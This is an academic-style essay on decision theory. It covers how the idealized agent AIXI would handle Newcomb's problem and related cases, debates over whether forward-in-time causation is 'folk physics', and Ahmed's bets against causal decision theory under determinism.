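Playing the game repeatedly does not necessarily help. Suppose AIXI starts by taking both boxes, finds the opaque box empty and collects $1,000. The tracking program and the "always empty" program both predicted this result. The "always full" program did not, so it is eliminated, which raises the tracking program's share once. The two remaining programs predict the same result for every further round of two-boxing, so their relative weights can change only if AIXI one-boxes.

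Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI's concern for future reward may lead it to explore. With 1,000 rounds left, trying one box costs $1,000 if the box is always empty, but gains $999,000 in this round and every later one if the contents track the action. The trial is therefore worthwhile even if the tracking program has only about a millionth of the weight. But AIXI also considers programs in which one-boxing even once ends all reward forever, and an agent that has always two-boxed has no evidence against them. The known convergence result, as stated in *The New AI*, is that AIXI's predictions approach the true probabilities given the agent's own earlier inputs and actions. This does not guarantee accurate predictions about actions it never takes.

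If AIXI did vary its choices and the contents matched them every time, it would learn this quickly. Provided the choices followed no simple pattern, a fixed program would have to list the contents round by round, adding one bit to its length each time. Even if the tracking program started out 100 bits longer than the fixed one, 91 such rounds would bring it past the 0.1% threshold.

Other learning agents may not settle on one-boxing even with this much experience. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate from experience how much each action is worth, in Newcomblike environments. They prove that such an agent cannot converge to a policy unless every action it chooses is optimal given that policy. Always one-boxing does not meet this condition if the predictor reads the policy, because the opaque box is then full and taking both boxes would pay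 $1,000 more. A learner that occasionally two-boxes at random would discover the extra $1,000. AIXI would never discover it this way, because it always takes the action with the highest value, so a correct forecast of its policy is also a correct forecast of its action.

All of this assumes that the box is sealed. If the agent sees the contents before it chooses, they are part of an earlier percept, and the chronological condition excludes any program in which that percept depends on the later choice. In every remaining program, the box has the same contents when the agent looks. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in all of these programs, except contrived ones in which the money disappears before the agent can take it. A video of the predictor filling the box, or enough knowledge of the predictor's methods for AIXI to work out the forecast itself, would have the same effect.

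### Explicit dependence and identical agents

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects that AIXI considers only explicit dependence, in which an outcome depends on an action that the model takes as an input. In his view, two identical AIXIs in a prisoner's dilemma would both defect, because each would hold the other's move fixed, as a causal decision theorist would.

With the payoffs used for Newcomb's problem, the prediction that two identical AIXIs defect is probably right for a single round, but it does not follow from the formula alone. AIXI also considers a program in which the other player's move copies its own action, and cooperation becomes the better choice if that program has just 0.1% of the weight. Two identical AIXIs with identical histories would also explore at the same moment, so if one ever tried cooperating, the other would too, and both would collect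 $1,000,000. Hutter's early paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* lists prisoner problems among the environments in which he claims the agent behaves optimally. But his claim covers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable.

Nesov is more cautious about Newcomb's problem. He thinks it is unclear what AIXI would do and sees no reason to expect it to one-box reliably. The worked case supports him. A program has to specify where the agent's action takes effect. If the action enters only at the agent's hand, two-boxing scores higher under that program. If it also enters at the predictor's forecast, one-boxing scores higher. AIXI's choice depends on how much weight each arrangement has. Neither arrangement represents the actual reason the forecast and the choice agree, which is that both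 depend on the same algorithm's output.

He also objects that AIXI counts a world several times if it contains several copies of the agent with the same observations, since a separate program can insert the action at each copy. This problem is real but probably smaller than it sounds. Each program needs extra bits to specify its copy, about ten bits to pick one out of a thousand, and the resulting lower weights largely offset the larger number of programs.

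Nesov concedes in a comment on the essay *AIXI and Existential Despair* that some of the programs AIXI considers compute what the world would do if the agent's algorithm returned a given output. If AIXI's history favored such a program, AIXI would handle copies and predictors of itself well. Nesov says he did not expect this and used to believe otherwise, but he does not claim that it would happen without suitable training.

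### Causal or evidential?

Other commentators regard AIXI as an evidential decision theorist because its programs can use its action to predict the contents of the box. If AIXI has learned that the predictor is always right, its programs will predict a full box if it one-boxes and an empty box if it two-boxes, so it will take one box. A causal decision theorist would treat the contents as the same whichever act it chose.

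The formula does not settle this dispute. Conditioning on an action and intervening on it give different results only if the model contains something that influences the action. AIXI's programs contain nothing that does, so the two operations give the same result. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) observes that expected utility is no longer straightforward to calculate without the dualistic view, and this is where causal and evidential theories begin to differ.

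The remaining disagreement is about which programs AIXI would come to favor. Those who expect it to one-box say that Newcomb's problem stipulates good evidence of the predictor's reliability. If AIXI still gave most of its weight to programs in which the boxes' contents are fixed, it would not have received that evidence, and so would not be facing Newcomb's problem.

Those who expect AIXI to two-box doubt that it would see evidence that the predictor's forecast depends on its action. Suppose AIXI watches the predictor correctly forecast the choices of a thousand other agents. The natural explanation is that each agent's makeup produced both its choice and the forecast. A program that makes an exception for AIXI, by having the forecast copy AIXI's action symbol, is longer and fits AIXI's observations no better. In the shorter program, the predictor bases its forecast of AIXI on facts that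 were already settled, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

The two-boxing side has the better argument for a one-shot problem. AIXI receives other players' choices as percepts but treats its own choice as an input, and a correlation among percepts does not by itself extend to that input. Likewise, an AIXI in the position of Nozick's would-be academic could watch scholars die of the inherited disease and still choose scholarship. The one-boxing side is right if the agent has a long record of the predictor matching its own varied choices, because AIXI treats any percept that reliably follows its actions as something it controls and has no further test for whether the connection is causal.

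### Environments that cannot read the policy

In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on which action the agent takes. AIXI's framework excludes predictors that respond instead to how likely the agent is to take a given action. Hoang proves a theorem about such predictors in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) and explains why the theorem does not apply to AIXI.

Hoang divides an agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs by Bayes's rule, and a decision system, which chooses. The epistemic system prefers the option with the highest expected reward, conditional on that option being chosen. It must give every option a positive probability, since conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same difficulty, in which an agent that knows what it will do gets 0/0 when it tries to evaluate any other action.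 AIXI avoids this because its actions are inputs, so it can evaluate any action without needing a probability for it.

By the theorem, for any number n of options, there is a decision problem in which every such agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a choice that is bad by its own standards. The proof uses n opaque boxes and a predictor with the same data and prior beliefs as the epistemic system.

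1. The predictor calculates the probability that the epistemic system gives to each box's being chosen.
2. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is no greater than 1/n. The predictor puts a prize in the first such box and leaves the others empty.
3. The epistemic system can repeat this calculation, so it knows where the prize is. But it gives that box a probability of at most 1/n, and must therefore expect, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, that the decision system will choose an empty one.

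For example, if there are two boxes and the agent thinks it is 70% likely to take box 1, it knows that the prize is in box 2 and that it has a 70% chance of missing it. If it instead thought it was more than 50% likely to take box 2, the prize would be in box 1.

AIXI escapes because its framework does not allow rewards to depend on this kind of self-estimate. Hoang expresses the assumption as an equation, which holds for any action X and any probabilities p and q:

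E[R | X and P(X) = p] = E[R | X and P(X) = q]

Once AIXI has taken action X, its expected reward R does not depend on how likely it was to take X. More generally, an environment's output may depend on past events and the latest action, but not on AIXI's policy, its rule for choosing actions in every possible situation. The tracking program meets this condition because it needs only the action. Some predictors do not, such as the one in a common version of Newcomb's problem that leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose at random. No program available to AIXI can distinguish one-boxing because of a coin toss from one-boxing deliberately, because both enter the program as the same symbol.

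Hoang does not regard AIXI's exemption from the theorem as a point in its favor, because the exemption holds only as long as nothing can inspect AIXI. When an agent is part of its environment, something else in that environment can study it and may then use what it learns to set the agent's rewards.

### Outputs that may not matter

Any machine built to approximate AIXI would be open to inspection, and it could also observe itself. *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that such a machine would probably come to doubt that its outputs have any effect, and would then behave erratically. The essay imagines a computer, A, in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire, in a universe with simple laws and a simple starting state. It assumes that once a program describes the universe, it takes another 10,000 bits to specify the signals on the two wires. Two models then fit everything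 A observes:

- In Model 1, A's outputs set the voltage on the output wire, and the rest of the universe follows physical law.
- In Model 2, the whole universe follows physical law, including the computer that runs A, and the model ignores the outputs it receives as input.

The two models make the same predictions about what actually happens, because physics already puts the right signals on the output wire. They differ only in what they predict would happen if A's output were different. Model 2 is around 10,000 bits shorter because it does not have to describe how to override the wire, so it receives almost all the weight.

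This alone would do no harm. Every action has the same value under Model 2, so Model 2 doesn't affect which action A chooses, and other models determine the choice. Nesov and another commenter make this point, but the essay already accepts it. Its argument depends on a third group of models, which are nearly as short as Model 2 but in which A's output does make a difference. In the essay's example, A's outputs have no effect unless A produces a particular string of 19 digits, which brings a large reward. A would try that string, find that nothing happened, and then try another.

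One commenter suggests that these models cancel out, since for every model that rewards a string there is another that penalizes it equally. The essay calls this extremely unlikely. A model of this sort that needs 50 more bits than Model 2 would still outweigh Model 1 by a factor of about 2^9,950, so the rewards and penalties would have to balance almost perfectly for Model 1 to affect AIXI's choice.

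A better objection starts from the fact that AIXI's programs have to account for percepts but receive actions as input. A program still needs extra code to connect an action to a wire. But Model 2 has to reproduce A's behavior wherever that behavior affects what A observes, and a short program can do this only if the computer follows from a short description of the universe. If A's input is an echo of its own complicated output, then "the input repeats the output" is a much shorter program than one that ignores the output and generates the same sequence some other way. For the ideal AIXI, Model 2 is impossible in such a case, because no computable program can reproduce an uncomputable agent's behavior indefinitely. The argument therefore applies only to approximations of AIXI, as intended in the essay.

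Approximations of AIXI have some protection too. The essay grants that A could check Model 1 against almost every signal on the output wire but would have time to check Model 2 against only a few, so A might never come to favor Model 2. It argues that this probably would not last. A competent reasoner should give some credence to a model that it cannot fully compute, just as people who have never simulated a brain believe that brains obey physics. A might also learn what produces its signals by observing its own hardware, or its inference system might use the fact that an algorithm generates its outputs. These are good reasons to expect trouble from a machine that reasons well about physics and still chooses by AIXI's rule. They do not show that its behavior is "almost certainly very arbitrary", as the essay claims, because that depends on how the machine approximates the ideal, which the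 essay does not specify. Some proposed repairs have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts.

The number of bits needed to connect an action to the world also matters in Newcomb's problem, where the tracking program has to connect the agent's action to the predictor's forecast as well as to the agent's own hand. One commenter suggests that a second location takes fewer bits to describe once a program has found the first. The person replying agrees but expects the number to remain large. In the illustration, just ten extra bits were enough to make AIXI take both boxes.

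## The objection that forward-in-time causation is folk physics

When causal decision theorists compare two acts, they hold the past fixed and let only later events differ. Critics call this folk physics, meaning that it belongs to the untrained, everyday picture of how the physical world works, like the belief that a moving object stops unless something keeps pushing it. Causal Map's *Wise as folk* (2025) recounts how social science writers came to put "folk" in front of anything ordinary people do with their minds.

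The phrase is a convenient label for a family of related arguments, and no single author owns it. Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, uses it for everyday physical reasoning in general. Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, prefers "folk science". Neither is attacking CDT at that point. Assembled from several writers, the argument against CDT has three premises:

1. The fundamental laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time.
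2. Those laws contain no interventions, that is, nothing that sets a variable from outside.
3. A theory of rational choice should not rest on something that physics lacks.

If all three premises are true, the forward direction has no special status, and a causal decision theorist needs another reason for holding the past fixed. The first two are close to correct, but the third is much harder to defend.

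### Laws without causes

Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He was attacking the idea that science looks for events that are always followed by the same effect. He argued that there must be some gap in time between a cause and its effect, because no two instants are next to each other, and that something can happen in that gap to prevent the effect. For example, a man puts a penny in a ticket machine, but an earthquake upsets the machine before the ticket comes out. To rule this out, we have to count the surroundings as part of the cause, but once we include enough of them, the cause is so complicated that it will probably never happen again.

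Advanced sciences use differential equations instead. Given the positions and velocities of a group of gravitating bodies at one instant, the equations yield their positions at any other instant, earlier or later. In this purely mathematical sense of "determine", the future determines the past as much as the past determines the future. Fernandes adds that the laws do not connect one local event to another in the way we expect of causes. A billiard ball's motion follows from the ball that hit it only if no other ball got in the way, so the laws determine its motion only given the state of the whole system. She also allows for small exceptions to the symmetry, such as the decay of particles called neutral K-mesons, but these do not straightforwardly explain why everyday causation always runs forward.

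Russell's paper comes closest to Newcomb's problem when it discusses wishes. People say that we can alter the future but not the past. Russell thought this was a tautology, since we define an effect as something that comes after its cause. It does not follow that the past would have been the same if our present wishes had been different, because our wishes depend on the past, and different wishes would have required a different past. The last claim is the kind of backtracking counterfactual that Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT has to exclude. Russell accepted it 57 years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem, but he drew no lesson from it about how to choose.

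Russell tried to explain why the past and future feel so different. We remember the past, and we usually wish only about what we don't know. A wish about the future and its fulfillment also often form what he called a practically independent system, one that the rest of the universe does not disturb in practice. Russell thought that ordinary talk of one event causing another describes such systems, and that it is lucky they exist. According to PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism*, he later became more accepting of causal terms in science. The same page describes neo-Russellianism, a contemporary descendant of his view, which treats causation as a higher-level phenomenon absent from fundamental physics.

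### A mass that moves for no reason

Norton presents a dilemma for the view that cause and effect govern nature at the most basic level. Either the principle of causality restricts what a science can claim, or it does not. Every substantial restriction so far has failed. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but by the nineteenth century physicists had grudgingly accepted that gravity did so. Philosophers then reduced causation to determinism, which quantum theory undermined. Even with the most complete description of a radium-221 atom, physicists can predict only that it has a 50% chance of decaying in the next 30 seconds. But if the principle places no restriction on science, then the word "cause" is just an honorific.

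Even Newtonian mechanics allows events without causes. In Norton's example, a mass sits at the top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by (2/3g) × r^(3/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With this shape, the outward acceleration of the mass is the square root of r. The mass can stay at the top forever, since r = 0 satisfies the equation. It can also stay there until an arbitrary time T and then slide off, following

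r = (t − T)⁴ / 144

Differentiating twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of r, as the law requires. Nothing happens at time T to start the motion, and the theory assigns no probabilities to the possible values of T. To make this less surprising, Norton suggests imagining someone pushing the mass up the dome at just the right speed for it to stop at the top. Newton's laws also allow the reverse of that motion, in which the mass rests at the top and then moves off.

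The dome is a good counterexample to the principle that every event has a cause, but CDT requires only a distinction between what depends on an agent's act and what does not.

Norton also has a constructive thesis that counts against the third premise. He thinks we can rely on causes wherever our best science implies that the world behaves as if they were fundamental. In his view, causes are about as real as caloric, the fluid that physicists once thought heat was. Heat isn't a fluid, but heat flowing along a metal bar does behave like a conserved fluid, provided that none of it turns into work. An engineer can therefore use the caloric theory for metal bars, though not for steam engines.

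On this view, a critic of CDT would have to show that Newcomb's problem is more like the steam engine than the metal bar. The agent's choice offers better support for this than the predictor's work does. The choice and its consequences are not isolated in Russell's sense, because the disposition that produces the choice has also influenced the contents of the box. The predictor examines the agent, makes a forecast and fills a box, and each of these steps has an ordinary causal description.

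### Interventions from inside the world

Some critics of CDT make a similar complaint about Pearl's do operator, which cuts an action off from its usual causes. They argue that nothing in physics corresponds to this cut, because every event that leads to a choice has a physical history. Random assignment in a medical trial also has physical causes, since the experimenter connects the treatment to a random number generator that she believes has nothing to do with the patients' health. And no one observes what would have happened if a patient had received the other treatment.

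All of this is true, and a defender of CDT can accept it, because the surgery on the graph defines a supposition and does not describe an event. A critic of the do operator can also still believe in causal structure. In physics, what happens in a small region depends directly only on what happens next to it in space and time, and one might count this pattern as causation without appealing to interventions. But the pattern alone does not determine which way causation runs, and statistics may not either. If A causes B and B causes C, the variables have the same independences as if C caused B and B caused A, so we cannot tell the two arrangements apart by passively observing these variables.

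A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbors. Suppose an apparatus elsewhere in the grid changes one cell in a small patch. We can predict what happens next by applying the do operator to that cell, or we can model the apparatus too and condition on the rule and on what the apparatus does. Both methods give the same prediction. The do operator is shorthand for an influence from outside the part of the world we are modeling, so it has no obvious use in a model of the entire grid.

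This lesson of the second premise supports Stern's doubt that a choice counts as an intervention when a predictor has read the disposition behind it. Fernandes similarly complains that interventionists such as Pearl stipulate, but never show, that human decisions meet their conditions for an intervention. CDT therefore needs a reason to treat a choice as if it came from outside, and neither fundamental physics nor the usefulness of the do operator in experiments provides one.

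### Effective and ineffective strategies

The best-known reply to Russell, by Nancy Cartwright, is about action. She agreed with him that fundamental physics contains no causal relations, but argued in a 1979 article that causal laws cannot be reduced to laws of probabilistic association, and that we need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones (summarized in Cavalcanti, 2009, *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*).

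For example, storms often follow a fall in a barometer's reading, and carpets often stay dry when someone closes the windows before a storm. Closing the windows is a good way to keep the carpets dry, but holding up the barometer's needle won't prevent a storm. An agent who knew only how often these things went together would not know which correlation to exploit. The laws of physics would not help much, since they connect complete states of the world at different times and do not sort local events into means and ends.

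This is a strong argument against the third premise. The premise also proves too much. If a decision theory could use only what appears in the fundamental laws, EDT would fail along with CDT. Fundamental physics contains no preferences, money or choices, and deterministic laws contain no probabilities, but evidential decision theorists need all of these.

Cartwright's argument does less to support two-boxing. She shows that agents need to distinguish effective from ineffective strategies, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether one-boxing is effective. Almost everyone agrees about the barometer case, so it doesn't settle that dispute. Many evidential decision theorists also think they can explain such cases without appealing to causation, by considering more carefully what the agent already knows when it chooses.

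A more plausible version of the third premise is that a good decision theory should also work in worlds with time machines. Our universe has three dimensions of space, but nobody builds that number into decision theory, because agents could face choices in a universe with more. Perhaps nobody should build in the direction of causation either. CDT can meet this demand without giving up causal notions, because its formulas take whatever causal structure the agent believes in, including one with backward arrows. AIXI is also fairly safe from the demand, since its programs can represent backward causation. The demand does count against anyone who makes forward-only arrows part of the definition of rational choice.

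### How reversible laws can produce a direction

Reversible laws can produce large-scale behavior that looks very different in the two directions of time. Fernandes uses the example of a box of gas that is partly spread out at a certain moment. Many microscopic arrangements of the particles are compatible with what we see. If we assume, as is standard, that these are equally likely and apply the laws forward, we correctly predict that the gas will very probably be more spread out later. But if we apply the laws backward, we wrongly conclude that it was probably more spread out earlier too.

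The usual fix is to add an assumption about the past. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements would look the same at large scale, so gas crowded into a corner has lower entropy than gas that fills the box. If we assume that the gas started in a low-entropy state, it was very likely less spread out earlier. The same assumption about the whole universe is called the Past Hypothesis. The philosopher David Albert argues that it also explains why there are records of the past and none of the future. A record, such as a footprint, is reliable evidence of what happened at another time even if we don't know what happened in between.

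In some mathematical models, a reversible dynamical system has large-scale statistics that follow a Bayes net whose arrows all point forward in time. A Bayes net is a graph in which each variable depends probabilistically on the variables with arrows into it. An intervention in one of these systems represents an influence on one part from outside that part. So the first premise gives no reason to expect causal direction to be an illusion. But these models don't settle whether an agent's choice counts as an outside influence when a predictor has studied the agent.

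They also suggest how forward-looking decision makers could have evolved. Suppose an animal's genes encode a deterministic algorithm that controls its behavior. In a simple environment, the algorithm could be a list of good responses, but in a complicated one the list would be too long. It would be better to simulate the results of doing A and of doing B, then do whichever looked better.

This evolutionary argument supports CDT only in environments without accurate predictors. If animals regularly faced Newcomb's problem, one-boxers would end up far richer, and natural selection might well eliminate two-boxers. A causal decision theorist can reply that selection acts on dispositions. A disposition to one-box causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT implies that the disposition is profitable. The reply is fair, but anyone who makes it can no longer cite evolutionary success as evidence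 that CDT is the right way to choose.

Different explanations of causal direction can also imply different choices in Newcomb's problem. As Fernandes describes it, Barry Loewer's method keeps the present large-scale state of the world fixed and varies only the microscopic state of the agent's brain. The money in the opaque box is part of that fixed state, so the method implies that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Fernandes asks why we should assume that changes in the brain are uncorrelated with changes in the surroundings. The question is especially pressing in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that they are correlated.

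### Deriving causal direction from deliberation

Fernandes instead starts from how agents use causes. On her account, A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Taking an umbrella is a cause of staying dry because deciding to take one in order to stay dry is good evidence of staying dry. The evidence is objective, so it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. The definition also doesn't require an actual agent, because it concerns what a decision would be evidence of.

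Deliberation is proper when three conditions hold: the decision is good evidence that the agent will do what it decides, the agent's evidence leaves open which option it will choose, and that evidence also leaves open whether the goal will come about. The last condition rules out some absurd conclusions, such as that taking an umbrella causes rain. Suppose Tamsin usually takes her umbrella when she sees rain, so that her decision to take it is good evidence of rain. If she has seen the rain, she already knows about it and cannot properly deliberate about bringing it about. If she hasn't, her decision is no longer correlated with it.

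Fernandes uses this to explain why causes come before their effects:

1. Because the universe began in a low-entropy state, there are records of the past, including memories, and nothing similar for the future.
2. An agent cannot deliberate about a decision that it remembers making, so deliberation comes before decision.
3. When a decision is correlated with something in the past, the connection runs through the agent's state during deliberation, such as a belief or a desire.
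4. If that state is part of the agent's evidence, it already settles the past matter, and deliberation for the sake of that matter is improper. If it is not, there is no reason to expect the correlation.
5. Decisions made in proper deliberation are therefore never evidence of past goals, though they can be evidence of future ones.

The same reasoning applies to the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. If the gene makes people smoke by making them want to, a woman who notices her desire to smoke already has evidence that she carries it. Smoking would give her no further evidence, so she may as well smoke. Evidential decision theorists have long used this defense to explain why they would not give up smoking in such a case.

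The third step is the weakest. A gene might influence decisions through a process the agent cannot detect. Fernandes replies that an agent's mental state can be evidence even if the agent fails to appreciate it, provided the state is accessible. But some influences may not be accessible, and if one of them produced a strong enough correlation, her account would imply that deciding not to smoke causes the absence of the gene. Few people would accept this. She says, though, that the account can tolerate some exceptions if it is right about enough central cases.

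The third step also fails in Newcomb's problem, at least if the predictor is infallible. The prediction matches the decision whatever the agent thinks, so no state of the agent during deliberation makes the decision irrelevant as evidence of the prediction. Fernandes accepts this, saying that her account needs to rule out backward causation only in realistic cases. She adds in a footnote that Newcomb's problem plausibly does involve backward causation, a view she shares with the philosopher Huw Price.

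This explanation of causal direction is awkward for two-boxers. According to Fernandes, causation runs forward because our decisions are not normally evidence about the past, but in Newcomb's problem they are. Taken literally, her definition makes one-boxing a cause of the million, so CDT would recommend one-boxing. A two-boxer could treat the problem as one of the exceptions, but would then need to defend the forward direction in some other way.

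### Betting against quantum mechanics

Cavalcanti gives the objection a basis in experimental physics. Entangled particles can give correlated results when people measure them far apart. The physicist John Bell proved that certain theories cannot reproduce all of these correlations. The theories explain the results by hidden variables, facts about the particles that the experimenters don't know, and they satisfy two conditions:

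- **Statistical independence:** the hidden variables are not correlated with the experimenters' choices of measurement.
- **Local causality:** given the hidden variables, the result for one particle does not depend on what happens to the distant one.

Cavalcanti points out that CDT makes assumptions of the same form. Lewis's formula gives each dependency hypothesis the same probability whatever the agent does, which corresponds to statistical independence. It also treats events the act cannot influence as independent of the act given the hypothesis, which corresponds to local causality.

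He illustrates the consequences with a game show. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of boxes, and each box has a partner in Brisbane, where her friend Charlie is. She presses either the red or the green button on each of her boxes while Charlie presses buttons at random on the partners. Every box then releases a marble of the chosen color, marked +1 or −1. The host multiplies the two numbers for each pair of boxes, averages the products for each combination of colors, and calculates

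F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

where the first color is Alice's. She wins $1,000,000 if F is greater than 2.8 and nothing otherwise. Or she can refuse to play and take $1,000.

Suppose that each box already contains a red and a green marble with fixed numbers. If the two marbles in a Brisbane box have the same number, their sum is +2 or −2 and their difference is 0. If the numbers are opposite, the sum is 0 and the difference is +2 or −2. To get F for a pair of boxes, we multiply the sum by Alice's red number, multiply the difference by her green number, and add the results. One of these terms is always 0, so F is always +2 or −2, and it seems that its average could not exceed 2. But Alice has watched the show many times, and almost everyone who plays wins, because the average comes out near 2.828. The host explains that the boxes somehow anticipated which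 buttons people would press.

If Alice follows CDT, she refuses to play. She can't influence the numbers on the marbles, so she has to ignore any correlation between them and her choices, and she calculates an expected F of at most 2. Seeing more players win would not change her mind, because the host's story already predicts their wins.

Physicists can set up this game with entangled particles instead of the boxes and two types of measurement instead of the buttons. Quantum mechanics allows F to reach 2√2 (about 2.828), and experiments routinely exceed the limit of 2. Whether CDT recommends playing depends on what the agent thinks causes the correlations. Cavalcanti considers four possibilities.

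| Causal hypothesis | What it implies about the correlations | Highest F that CDT can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlations | They have no causal explanation, and acts affect only their own future | 2 |
| Nonlocal causation | Events at one particle can affect the distant one | 2.828 |
| Superdeterminism | A shared past correlates the hidden variables with the choices of measurement | 2 |
| Retrocausality | The choice of measurement affects earlier hidden variables | 2.828 |

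He is confident about superdeterminism, which has the same structure as the game show, and slightly less confident about acausal correlations. All four hypotheses fit the experimental results, so the agent cannot find out which one is true by repeating the experiment.

Cavalcanti also argues that even a tiny credence in the losing hypotheses would make a CDT agent bet against quantum mechanics. If ε is the agent's credence that one of them is true, its expected F is at most 2ε + 2.828 × (1 − ε), which is below 2.828 whenever ε is above 0. With a credence of 1%, this upper bound is about 2.820. The host could then require an F above 2.825, and the agent would supposedly refuse to play.

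This step is mistaken, because the prize depends on whether F passes the threshold, not on its average across hypotheses. The same causal hypothesis presumably applies to every pair of particles in the experiment, so an agent with a credence of 1% in the losing hypotheses should, by CDT's reckoning, be 99% confident that a long run would give an F near 2.828. Playing is then worth about $990,000 to the agent. If the host offered $995,000 for not playing, the agent would take it and give up an almost certain million. Any credence in the losing hypotheses can therefore cost the agent something, but a small credence costs only a small part of the prize. The agent would turn down the original game for $1,000 only if its credence in them were above 99.9%.

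The example is an even greater challenge to CDT than the absence of causal arrows from the equations of physics. It also makes Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as unrealistic. In the smoking case, the agent may be able to detect the desire that connects the gene to the choice. But if hidden variables explain the quantum correlations, Cavalcanti argues that no agent could know them, because an agent who did could use them to send signals faster than light. A causal decision theorist who believes in superdeterminism can repeat Lewis's reply that the riches were reserved for the irrational. One who believes in nonlocal causation or retrocausality can play the game and win, but has to give up the idea that acts influence only events in their future that light could reach.

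### Does the objection favor one-boxing?

If the forward direction has no special status in fundamental physics, two-boxers lose the argument that physics requires us to hold the past fixed when we suppose a different choice. This matters for their dominance argument, which fails if we divide the cases by whether the forecast is right or wrong instead of whether the box is full or empty. Two-boxers divide the cases by the box's contents because the act has no causal influence on them, so they need an account of causal influence that supports this claim.

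One-boxers do not gain a corresponding argument. Russell may be right that the past would have been different if our wishes had been different, but that does not tell us how. Many microscopic histories could have led the agent to take one box. To conclude that the opaque box would have been full, we have to ask which of these histories are likely, given a low-entropy beginning and a reliable predictor. That gives us the probability of a full box conditional on one-boxing, which evidential decision theorists were already using. We cannot infer from the reversibility of the laws whether this probability should guide choice, because that is a question about rationality.

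The objection therefore defeats a bad argument for two-boxing but not a better one. Two-boxers can accept that causation is absent from fundamental physics and still claim that it is an objective feature of the large-scale world, as real as the difference between records and predictions. They must then show that the best explanation of this feature still applies when a predictor has read the agent's disposition. Loewer's method implies that it does, but Fernandes's implies that it does not.

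## Determinism and holding the past fixed

If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any earlier time together determine what an agent does. So in any possible world where the agent does something else, either the past or the laws must be different. A causal decision theorist would like to hold both fixed, because nobody can influence either. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, points out that the facts outside an agent's control are not closed under logical consequence. The agent controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they imply what it will do, which is supposed to be under its control.

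### Small miracles and different pasts

Lewis's solution was to hold the past fixed and allow a slight violation of the laws of nature. Suppose Nixon does not press the button on his washing machine, and we ask what would have happened if he had. Lewis considered worlds that match ours exactly until shortly before that moment. Then, in violation of our laws, a neuron fires that did not fire in our world, and Nixon presses the button. Lewis called this violation a small miracle. From then on everything follows our laws, and an hour later Nixon's clothes are clean. On this account, CDT recommends two-boxing because the worlds it compares match until just before the choice, so the predictor put the same contents in the box in each of them.

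The philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr instead hold that if an agent had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different all the way back. If determinism is true, this makes every counterfactual about an act a backtracking one, although the differences in the past may be tiny.

Both views have odd consequences. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, think it sounds wrong to say that Newtonian physics would have been false if someone had dropped a cup. It sounds just as wrong to say that the early stages of the big bang would have been different in that case. Dorr replies that the second claim concerns only very specific facts, such as the exact arrangement of atoms. Hardly anyone tries to discover such facts, although many people spend their lives trying to discover the laws.

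The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised two bets in which, unlike in most decisions, something the agent cares about depends on a stray neuron or a displaced atom.

### Betting on the past

*Causal Decision Theory is false* describes an agent, Suzie, who believes that determinism is true and that she is still free to choose. She can raise her hand or lower it, and each act places a bet on a proposition P. P is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws together determine that she now lowers her hand.

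| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Lower hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

P is about the state of the world in 10 million BC, which Suzie cannot affect. If p is her probability for P, CDT values raising her hand at 11p − 1 dollars and lowering it at 11p − 10 dollars, so raising comes out $9 better whatever p is. But she knows before choosing that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, while if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. A bookmaker could therefore take $1 from anyone who follows CDT each time they played.

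Suzie can win the $10 only by raising her hand when the past and the laws determined that she would lower it. Ahmed concludes that raising her hand amounts to betting, at ten to one, that the laws of nature will fail. One might object that the table should leave out the two impossible outcomes, which would make lowering her hand the right choice under CDT. He replies that a causal decision theorist cannot leave them out, because CDT's own formula gives them weight.

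CDT also recommends the less profitable act in a Newcomb problem with an infallible predictor, so a committed two-boxer may think Ahmed's case adds nothing new. Ahmed gives two reasons to take his case more seriously than Newcomb's. First, many people are happy to take both boxes, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, thought she should lower her hand. Second, he says only a "space cadet" would believe in a supernatural predictor, whereas sensible people believe in determinism.

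The first reason is weaker than it looks. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz says his intuition about this bet, to the extent he has one, favors raising the hand. Anyone who two-boxes against an infallible predictor can also favor raising it on principle, because P is already true or false and raising the hand pays $9 more either way. Schwarz thinks the bet on the laws is the real challenge.

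### Betting on the laws

In Williamson and Sandgren's version of Ahmed's second case, a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She is very confident that it does. She has to endorse L or deny it, and she cares only about being right, so clearly she should endorse it.

CDT with small miracles can recommend denying it. There are two situations in which endorsing L would make her right:

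- She does endorse L, and L is true. Then the past and L determined that she would endorse it. If she had denied it, there would have been a small miracle, L would have been false, and her denial would have been correct.
- She denies L, but L would have been true if she had endorsed it. The world in which she endorses L shares her actual past. If L were true in both worlds, she would do the same thing in both. So L is actually false, and her denial is correct.

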